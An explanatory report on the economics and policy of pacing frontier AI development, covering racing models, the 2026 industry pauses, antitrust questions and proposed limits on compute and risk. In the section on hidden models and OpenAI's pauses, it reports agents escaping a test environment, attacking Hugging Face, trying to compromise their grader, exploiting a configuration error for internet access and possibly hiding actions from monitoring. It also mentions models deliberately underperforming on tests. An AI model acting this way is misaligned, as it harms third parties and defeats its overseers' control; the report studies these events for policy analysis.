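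Whichever force Gan removes first accounts for more of the reduction in risk. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the chance under the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first lowers it to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for about 65% of the gap.

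The order matters because the two forces multiply each other's effects. A company that counts only a third of the hazard will take the same risk for a third of the reward, so ignoring the others' losses makes the prize three times as effective at speeding it up. With either force alone, the companies would put at most about 3% of their compute into capability research.

The common rule in the table nearly halts capability research, cutting it to about one eight-hundredth of its racing share. It still ends after 69 months because compute would have grown nearly 3,000-fold by then. Sustaining that growth for almost six years is a strong assumption. If the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best research share would be 7.7%, the takeoff period would last 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

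The common rule is also the best one for the companies rather than for society, because Gan leaves out what customers gain from better AI and what everyone outside the industry would lose in a catastrophe.

### More companies, or shared discoveries

Adding companies makes each one race harder, because each has more rivals to take the prize from and is responsible for a smaller part of the industry's hazard. To accept a month's delay, a racing company demands a 5.0% reduction in hazard with two companies, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. At that level, companies put everything except the fixed 5% for safety into capability research.

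This assumes that the total hazard at a given research share is the same however many companies there are. If each new company adds its own hazard, competitive pressure peaks at three companies, and research shares can fall as more join. Total risk still rises with the number of companies in every case Gan calculated, up to five companies.

Sharing discoveries has the opposite effect. In an idealised open-source industry, every company publishes its capability findings immediately, so they all work from the same frontier and the contest to get ahead disappears. The hazard externality disappears too, because each company's research now brings everyone's arrival forward and adds to everyone's danger in the same proportion. Companies then choose the same pace as they would under the common rule, without anyone enforcing it.

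Actual open-weight releases are far from this ideal. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026. A company can also publish a model while keeping its methods secret. Gan acknowledges that publication delays and private research would bring back part of the contest, and that foreign rivals would read the findings too. Gan's model covers only AI that escapes its developers' control, so it leaves out people who misuse open-weight AI.

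In Gan's model, if only one of the three racing companies slows to the pace a common rule would set, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction the rule would bring if it bound all three. Raising every company's safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the chance only to 54%, because the companies respond to the lower danger by racing harder. Gan concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety audits that sets no limit on speed, would not slow the race.

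### Where the fit fails

The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies come from the AI Futures Project's August 2026 post *How to pace the US frontier*. The post gives them "for the sake of example" and describes both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe as highly uncertain. It also estimates that a government cap on each company's risk could reduce the 75% to about 40%. Gan applies this estimate to a different policy. He assumes that a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff would achieve the same reduction, and uses that to set how fast safety knowledge grows.

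Lowering the 75% to 25% and refitting the model makes the hazard externality matter slightly more than the prize. Removing the contest first now closes 69% of the gap, and the average over both orders falls to 44%.

If the danger of a full-speed takeoff is below about 12%, no value of κ fits the 50% share. A month of delay then removes so little hazard that discounting and the hazard externality alone would push companies past that share. This limit is awkward because Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the danger at 5% to 10%. Those surveys did not ask about a takeoff at full speed, which would presumably be more dangerous. But someone who accepts their figures can explain why companies would hurry without a contest for the prize.

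The fit also fails if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. The same danger is then packed into fewer months, so each month spent with a given system is riskier and getting through the takeoff quickly becomes more attractive. With a nine-month takeoff, a company whose rivals use a 50% research share would do better either by almost stopping or by going as fast as it can. Takeoffs this short are realistic, since the median forecasts from the AI Futures Project's own model run from 9 to 18 months. Companies still race in these cases. If κ stays at 0.075, they use the maximum research share when the takeoff lasts 9 or 12 months.

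Another weakness is that companies can't change speed along the way. Gan places three quarters of the hazard in the second half of the capability scale, which a racing company covers in its last three months. A company that could slow down only for that stretch would probably get more safety from each month of delay. The AI Futures Project makes a similar objection to limiting research to a constant share of compute, because most of the extra time would come at low levels of capability, where it is least useful.

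### Racing for a prize that isn't worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of companies from different assumptions. Its firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. In Gan's model, each company brings its own compute, and the compute it takes out of research goes to customers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead hold the industry's total resources fixed. When those resources are divided among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous when it does.

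They also find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a firm that drops out would suffer in a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

Giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI. If there are fewer firms than this critical number, it also makes AGI less dangerous, because the firms spend enough of the extra on safety. If there are more, the danger rises. A limit on computing power could therefore make an industry with few firms less safe.

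*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, arguing that the risk of a shared catastrophe does not affect the decision to race, because every competitor would suffer it whoever wins. That holds only if a company's choice does not change the danger. In Gan's model, each of three companies controls a third of the hazard, so the danger restrains each of them somewhat. How much it restrains a company depends on how much safer the world would be if that company alone slowed down. A company that expects hardly any difference has little reason to slow down, even if it takes the danger very seriously.

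The effect of rivalry on the pace depends partly on how companies react when one of them slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down too when a company makes a credible commitment to safety. In Gan's model, when one of three companies slows down slightly, the others do the same only if the prize is worth more than three times the business each company keeps whether or not it wins. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. Fudenberg and Koh add that rivals find it harder to sustain a slower pace when they can't see each other's capabilities, which is a problem in AI because companies' best models are often unreleased.

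Loury, Gan, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues all predict that the technology arrives earlier when there are more competitors. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all assume a valuable prize for being first, and most of the result follows from that assumption.

### What the record shows

The lead in AI changes hands often. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, first place on Epoch AI's index has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held the longest lead since then, at just over three months. These figures seem to count models rather than companies, so they would include times when a company overtook its own model.

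Frequent changes in the lead show that the race is close, but not that rivals are speeding each other up. If five companies ignored one another and each took the lead with a new model every 35 weeks, on evenly staggered dates, the lead would change every seven weeks. To show that competition affected the timing, researchers would have to find that companies brought releases forward when a rival was about to overtake them.

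The rise in pace is also hard to attribute to competition. The index began to rise faster around the time GPT-4 lost its lead, which fits Harris and Vickers's prediction that effort rises as the gap narrows. But Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. A new technique can speed up every company without any change in rivalry, and it can also narrow the gaps between them. Competition probably helped the technique spread quickly, but it is much less clear that competition caused its discovery.

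A close race may weaken the incentive to hurry. The economist DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, argues that if the top model's advantage over the rest has really shrunk from 26% to 6%, the market is no longer winner-take-all. In Gan's terms, κ or the prize would then be smaller. Halving κ cuts the research share to 8% and lengthens the takeoff period to 29 months. But a company that believes a decisive advantage is still to come has reason to race even if today's small leads are worth little.

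Investment is also ambiguous evidence of a race. In Loury's model, rivalry leads firms to overspend, but a monopolist that expected large profits from AI would also build data centres. More tellingly, UChicago Harris notes that company leaders warn about the dangers of advanced AI and call for regulation while investing billions of dollars in building it. Firms caught in a race would behave this way because a rule that binds everyone removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful, but so would leaders who believe their own company is the safest one to build it.

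Shorter safety testing would be the most worrying sign. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* claims that evidence of companies trading safety for speed is becoming "increasingly observable". Companies do have an incentive to cut tests, because waiting two weeks for METR to run its task suite on a new model would use up more than a quarter of the seven weeks that a leading model typically stays on top. But this doesn't prove that companies have cut tests because of rivals, since tests can also get shorter when the tools improve or when a new model differs little from the last one. Better evidence would be a company that dropped planned tests after a rival announced a release.

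## Whether companies can slow down without a government

In Gan's model, each company picks one pace at the start and keeps to it. Real companies can watch a rival and change speed in response, so one company's restraint can depend on another's. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when two firms that care only about profit would slow down in this way without a government forcing them to.

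### Two firms and a safety threshold

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate, *g*, between 0 and 1. Both firms are safe while the more capable one is at or below the threshold. Above it, both face a hazard that stays the same or rises as the distance grows, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the firms pause above the threshold, they remain in danger until it catches up, because the dangerous system still exists.

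A firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β, so both firms earn more when their capabilities rise by the same amount.

Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β, but they face a hazard of λ (lambda). If both pace, which here means moving along the threshold at speed *g*, their profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but they face no hazard. Both firms do at least as well by pacing when

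λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

A second condition determines whether racing can last. Imagine a leader whose rival will race whatever the leader does. If the leader slows to speed *g*, it gives up (1 − *g*)α in profit growth and avoids the hazard until the rival draws level. Slowing down for a while is worthwhile when

λ > (1 − *g*)α

If the hazard varies with distance, λ is the effective hazard, the constant hazard at which racing from the threshold would have the same value.

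The table applies these conditions to the numbers in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples (α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3). With these numbers, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Payoffs are discounted profits divided by the current rate of profit, and the units are arbitrary.

| Effective hazard | Both race forever | Both pace forever | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (low) | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing only |
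| 0.9 (intermediate) | 0.34 | 0.40 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 (high) | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing only |

When the hazard is low, the firms race because they both prefer it. Threatening to race forever if a rival stops pacing would not deter a rival that prefers to race. When the hazard is intermediate, both firms prefer pacing, but neither wants to slow down alone, as in the stag hunt. When the hazard is high, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so racing is no longer an equilibrium.

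"Low" here means low for the firms, which count only their own lost profits. A hazard low enough that they are content to race could be far too high for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they also counted some of society's losses.

Faster safety progress also favours pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, firms give up less growth by slowing to the threshold's speed, and the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. In Gan's model, by contrast, companies respond to more safety research by racing harder, because the research makes haste less dangerous at every level of capability. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety work raises the speed at which a firm can go without any danger. Gan's model better fits a safeguard that makes accidents rarer, while Fudenberg and Koh's better fits research that shows developers how to build the next system safely.

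### Why a leader might wait for its rival

A leader that slows down loses some of its lead, so it needs a reason to slow down. Suppose it is at the threshold, 0.1 ahead of its rival, and the effective hazard is 0.9. The formulas give it a payoff of 0.345 if it races on. If it slows to speed 0.5 while the rival races, the rival draws level after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then slows down too, the leader's payoff is 0.370, because it has given up a small lead for lasting safety. If the rival keeps racing and the leader has to join in, the payoff is only 0.340, because the period of safety was short.

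The leader therefore waits only if it expects the rival to stop at the threshold. The rival has good reason to stop there, because the hazard depends only on the more capable firm. The rival's speed added no danger while it was behind, but once the firms are level, it would create a hazard for itself by going further.

Firms in the model can also wait too long to slow down. A leader far above the threshold would have to pause for a long time before safety caught up, and it would face the hazard throughout. Fudenberg and Koh find that such a leader races forever, even in the equilibrium where it would have paced if it had started closer to safety. If today's systems are already far ahead of safety research, the danger could be great and companies could still have no commercial reason to slow down.

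### Models that rivals cannot see

So far, we have assumed that each firm can see exactly how capable the other is. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that hide new capabilities until they deploy them, after a fixed lag *L*. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before the rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it cannot undo the lead.

With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, the firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is no longer than about 0.61 units of time. At that lag, a firm that cheats gains a lead of about 0.3, which makes its profit about 36% higher than if the firms were level. With a longer lag, both firms would still prefer mutual pacing, but each would gain by cheating, so secrecy turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. The firms can sustain pacing at every lag only if the hazard is high.

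Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing their internal progress, for example by letting a third party such as METR monitor it from inside the firm. A firm gains less by cheating the sooner a rival learns of the breach.

Their model assumes that a hidden system neither earns money nor endangers anyone until its developer deploys it. An incident in July 2026 contradicts the assumption about danger. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment during an evaluation of their hacking ability. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model. Companies also use unreleased models to speed up their own research, so a hidden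 model can increase both the danger and its developer's lead well before rivals see it.

### The pauses of 2026

After the attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed its other workloads one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while it strengthened its research systems and expanded monitoring.

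When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. So were many workloads involving Astra, an upcoming model that the company thought might have a critical level of hacking ability. Smaller training runs continued, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products also continued.

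The new precautions also take computing power to run. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though it said the share varies a lot between workloads. This is a rare published figure for how much capacity a safety measure takes up.

The next pause was broader and shorter. On 20 September, OpenAI found that a research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that the company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI used teams of agents to attack its defences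 and fixed the weaknesses they found. Its frontier models now train without live internet access and practise browsing on stored copies of web pages.

Outsiders can check only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a separate pilot review earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

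Anthropic's clearest slowdown came later and did not follow an incident. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to protect the new model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, and that it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

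Another Anthropic rule bars any newly trained model that advances the frontier from helping to build future models for 14 days, except through safety work. This is meant to give people time to study the model before it speeds up research. The rule probably slows development only slightly, because the previous model can keep helping in the meantime.

Not all rivals slowed down too. The title of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's August pause with an acceleration at Meta, though a headline is weak evidence. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and Anthropic's pretraining delay began that same month. Google made those releases before Anthropic announced the delay, so they can't show how Google responded to it. OpenAI also kept releasing models, including Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by 26 November,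 according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For the industry as a whole, it is a small delay. The best score on Epoch AI's index rises by 14 points a year, or about 1.6 points in six weeks, which is a twelfth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A six-week delay by one company sets the frontier back by less than that, because its rivals keep going and its own other research continues.

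In the high-hazard region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader slows down briefly even if its rival keeps racing. The pauses somewhat resemble this, but there is a simpler explanation for OpenAI's. In the model, a disaster hits both firms equally, but when OpenAI's agents attack another company, OpenAI takes most of the blame, so it had reason to stop and fix its systems even if it thought the danger to the whole industry was low. It also tied both restarts to its own defences rather than a rival's actions. Anthropic's delay is better evidence that a company is willing to slow down for safety, since no incident forced it, but it is only one case.

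Both companies have also made open-ended promises. OpenAI has pledged to slow or stop the development of any system it finds it cannot sufficiently safeguard. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely. Each company would judge for itself when its promise applied. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would know when to stop. A rival cannot predict a pause that depends on another company's private judgement, so such promises do little to persuade it that slowing down is safe for business.

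### From a staff letter to the White House

Employees called for pacing before their chief executives did. By mid-September, 1,386 people who worked at frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement first published in July 2026. They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development, but did not ask their employers to slow down alone.

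On 12 September, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said he wrote it because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a more capable group of agents might do. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

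He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) argues that the company was agreeing to let others watch it, not to slow down. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings just because they were unfavourable. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, being watched matters a great deal because it makes it less risky for a rival to hold back. But monitoring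 can sustain a slow pace only if the companies also want one.

Other AI leaders replied quickly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that pacing was needed and promised evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI (also called SpaceXAI), wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, but President Trump rejected a slowdown.

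Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model can prevent misuse. But if research continues at full speed, withholding also widens the gap between what a company has and what its rivals can see, and pacing is hardest to sustain when that gap is wide.

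Evaluators have since begun work, with less access than Amodei described. Mowshowitz writes that companies have not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect their intellectual property. METR's November review of Anthropic shows that this kind of transparency still needs much improvement, because its estimated range for the company's acceleration was too wide for a rival to tell a modest speed-up from a very large one.

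In November OpenAI suggested a measure that is easier to compare, the perplexity of pretrained models. It published a record of how its own models' perplexity had improved over time and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If every company reported it promptly for internal models, rivals could notice an acceleration before the next release. But perplexity covers only pretraining, so a company could still race ahead through reinforcement learning.

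The companies made their one joint commitment through the White House. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties and nothing about the speed of development. Audits could help with pacing if they showed rivals how fast a company was advancing, but audits that check only safety controls don't show this. The accord could still lower risk by improving those controls, but it gives no company a reason to expect the others to slow down. That expectation seems to be what matters, since Gan finds that one company's restraint achieves little.

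### Is a joint slowdown legal?

Amodei acknowledged that companies might need the government's help to agree on a pace. The obstacle in the United States is the Sherman Act, which forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors, including bare agreements to restrict output, as illegal in themselves. Courts don't weigh the benefits of these agreements, so a good safety argument probably wouldn't make one legal. They judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits against harm to competition.

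The antitrust risk depends largely on what the companies agree to do. If they promised to slow capability development together, a court could see it as an agreement to restrict output. The risk would be lower if they shared the cost of safety research and each set its own timetable. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research partial protection. Embedded evaluators raise the fewest problems, since a company can admit them without coordinating with other companies.

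Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google within days of the essay, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination on pace would need a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one.

The case matters for the kind of pacing Fudenberg and Koh describe, in which each firm watches the other and acts in its own interest, without any agreement. A company that slows down on its own, expecting its rivals to do the same, probably has a better defence than one that has signed a timetable. But if chief executives say in public that everyone should slow down, and then do so, a plaintiff can cite their statements. If courts accept such statements as evidence of a conspiracy, companies will find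 it harder to build the shared expectations that pacing depends on.

Some critics reply that the companies need no special permission. Experts cited in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* say that existing legal doctrines allow coordination to prevent catastrophic risks, and that US authorities have said competitors may share information about cybersecurity. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and saw no need for a waiver. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise argues that the companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. These replies are convincing about sharing the details of an attack or a testing method, but much weaker about a joint limit on speed, which is what would slow the race.

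The government has shown little interest in granting an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time. By 7 October the companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators. The title of Koenig (2026), *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, summarizes the administration's response.

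### Whether pacing protects incumbents

Ferguson suspects that the leading companies want to keep newcomers out. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes the same case at greater length, arguing that rules a rich company can easily afford could ruin a small one, and that open-source models may be the greatest long-term threat to companies like Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks.

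Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In response, The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* cites the economist George Stigler, who argued half a century ago that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. On that view, a company's request for rules doesn't prove that the company is sincere.

The choice of evaluators adds to the suspicion. The American Conservative points out that METR receives some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. These connections are a good reason for someone other than the companies to choose and pay the evaluators, but they don't show that evaluation itself is a trick.

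The objection is right that a voluntary slowdown would serve the companies' interests, since firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model slow down only when they expect to profit from it. Profit alone therefore can't distinguish a cartel from a safety measure. A better test is whom the slowdown restrains and when it ends. In the model, followers may race until they catch up, the leader loses its advantage, and the firms speed up again if safety progress does. A cartel would hold back smaller rivals and keep its limits after the danger had passed. But the model includes no third firm trying to enter and no customers who lose from slower progress, so it can't be used to judge whether a real slowdown would be fair to new entrants or customers.

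Transparency doesn't remove the risk that an agreement to slow down becomes a cartel. Seeing one another's progress helps rivals sustain a safe pace, but it also helps them enforce a cartel, because each can check that the others are keeping to the deal. An outside body that decides when the limits end would reduce this risk, but a purely private arrangement has no such body.

Exempting smaller developers would partly answer the objection, but critics also oppose rules aimed only at the frontier. Freedom Bunker relays a reaction to Amodei's November essay in which Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, argues that such rules would let incumbents write them and then keep newcomers out. Amodei does not think voluntary cooperation is enough. In his September essay he called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method of pacing, because it would cover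 those unwilling to cooperate, and in November he asked Congress for a legal speed limit.

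## What a government can limit to slow development

A legal speed limit like the one Amodei asked Congress for has to apply to something inspectors can check. Capability is hard to check, because a company could train a model to do badly on tests. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project proposes four limits on what companies do. A government could halt work on frontier models, set minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, keep companies' newest models out of AI research, or cap the risk each company runs.

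The project's staff spent about a week on these ideas and call them tentative. They would start with the halt, which is the simplest, and work towards the risk cap, which they think would be best if done well. They would use either the minimum shares or the rule on research models, but not both.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) tests versions of all four in a model similar to his model of racing companies, but with a single company that obeys the rules. He again uses the AI Futures Project's example of an 18-month takeoff with a 75% chance of catastrophe, so his results can't independently confirm the project's views.

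### A temporary halt

Under a halt, companies stop improving their frontier models, including unreleased ones. The government could require them to use their compute only to serve outside customers and leave the rest idle. Auditors would then only have to check that no chips are training or improving models. A halt works immediately, at whatever stage the government imposes it. The AI Futures Project sees it as a stopgap until a rule that allows training is ready.

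Companies could prepare for a halt by generating training data in advance, and their engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run. A complete halt also stops safety research that needs compute. In Gan's model, safety knowledge still grows at half its usual rate during a halt, because researchers can learn from models in use. If the company moves its capability-research compute into safety research, safety knowledge grows at 2.16 times the usual rate. But auditors would then have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which is much harder than checking that nobody is training.

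### Minimum shares of compute

A less drastic rule would require each company to use at least, for example, 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The table applies this rule to a hypothetical company with a million chips, which initially divides its compute the way Gan assumes a company at full speed would.

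| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Outside customers | 450,000 chips | 700,000 chips |
| Safety research | 50,000 chips | 250,000 chips |
| Capability research | 500,000 chips | 50,000 chips |

The AI Futures Project assumes that some of the safety work would also advance capability, by the same amount as spending another 5% of the company's compute on capability research. Capability research would therefore have the equivalent of 100,000 chips, or 10% of the total. Under the arrival formula in Gan's racing model, cutting the research share from 50% to 10% lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to about 28. Without the spillover from safety work, it would last about 33 months.

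Real companies may start with a different division of compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites accounts from Anthropic that imply at most 38% of its compute spending went to serving paying customers. A 70% minimum would be a bigger change for such a company.

Fixed shares slow the early part of takeoff most. In the example, they increase the time spent in the first half of the capability scale from 15.1 to 24.5 months, but in the second half only from 2.9 to 3.7 months, because compute has grown so much by then. A government could raise the minimum shares as models improve, and the AI Futures Project wants governments to learn to measure capability well enough to do so.

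Outside auditors with the access of a privileged employee would check how companies use their compute. A company could get around the customer share by having an outside firm generate training data with the company's models and send it back, or by training on its customers' conversations. The project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data.

Publication is meant to enforce the safety share. If a company used that compute for capability research, it would pay the full cost and give the results to its rivals, so auditors could check that the company publishes its work rather than judge whether each experiment counts as safety research. But a company may keep its best code out of experiments it has to publish, which would make the research less relevant to its most advanced models. The project would therefore start with a safety share of about 5%,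 let auditors approve exceptions for sensitive details, and raise the share to 25% only if the work advances safety without advancing capability much.

More safety research doesn't have to slow development, because it could use compute that would otherwise serve customers. Gan calculates that if customers gave up 11.5% of the services they would receive during takeoff, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 51% without delaying any capability. The estimate depends on safety research being as productive as Gan assumes. It also requires a rule that stops the company from putting more compute into capability research when the danger falls, as companies do in his racing model.

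### An age limit on research models

The third proposal targets the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. It would bar companies from using a model to do or assist with AI research until at least nine months after the model finished training. Anthropic's own rule keeps a new frontier model out of most such work for 14 days.

This limit has the most effect late in the takeoff period, when models improve fastest. By Gan's formulas, using nine-month-old models at the start of takeoff would make research about 1.2 times slower than using the newest ones. At the end of a full-speed takeoff, it would make research nearly seven times slower. The actual difference would be smaller, because the rule would already have slowed frontier progress.

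The AI Futures Project likes that the rule has a larger effect if takeoff is fast. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up research have less reason to object, because they would expect the rule to change little. The rule would also delay the point at which an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals. The public would probably get new models before companies used them for research, which would give society more time to respond.

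To enforce the rule, auditors would have to look at what models do inside a company and decide which activities count as AI research. Exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety work would be useful but would create loopholes. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post added that it would be hard to define when training ends. Without a clear definition, a company could keep updating an old model and claim that it still met the age limit.

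A delay late in takeoff can also increase the danger if researchers don't use the time well. Gan compares rules that each delay some capability by up to a year. If safety research achieves nothing, fixed compute shares raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, while an age limit raises it by 16.8 points. The age limit does more harm because it keeps the company for longer at the stage when its models in use are most dangerous.

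### A cap on assessed risk

Compute shares and model ages are only indirectly related to danger. The AI Futures Project's preferred rule would limit danger itself, for example by requiring each company to keep the existential risk it creates below 1% a month. Several independent assessors, with the same access as an employee, would forecast the risk from a company's plans for a coming period. The government would use a weighted average of their forecasts, and each assessor's forecast would have the same weight for every company.

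Under a risk cap, a company slows down only when that is the best way to reduce the danger. It could instead withdraw a misaligned model, pay for more monitoring, or use a safer design that needs ten times as much compute. The cap mostly affects the late stages of development, when the danger is greatest. Gan's version allows each of three companies a risk of about 1.6% a month, which they don't exceed until month 13 even at full speed.

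A cap of 1% a month would still permit enormous risks by the standards of other industries. The AI Futures Project notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration limits the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour. The cap would allow a risk about 14,000 times higher per hour, for a much worse disaster. The project suggests 1% because it doubts that companies could do much better during a rapid takeoff.

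A monthly cap also limits total risk only loosely. The cap allows Gan's three companies a combined hazard of 4.92% a month. If they stayed at that limit for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. In his simulations the total is much lower, because the companies stay well below the cap for most of the period. A separate limit on total risk would remove this weakness.

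Governments may also want to limit the delay, since the AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Whether a government can promise both a cap on danger and a limit on delay depends on how quickly safety research reduces danger. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows if nobody did any safety research, so researchers have to halve the danger nearly six times. If the company uses all its compute for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the total is about 17 months. The company has 30 months, including a year of delay added to the original 18 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, 30 months of safety research alone would not be enough, and the government would have to break one of its promises.

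A government that fixes compute shares knows roughly how long the delay will be, but not how much safer the delay will make people. Under a risk cap, the length of the delay is uncertain. If productivity is half what was assumed, Gan's company needs 25 months of delay to stay under the cap, and if it is a quarter, the company needs 52.

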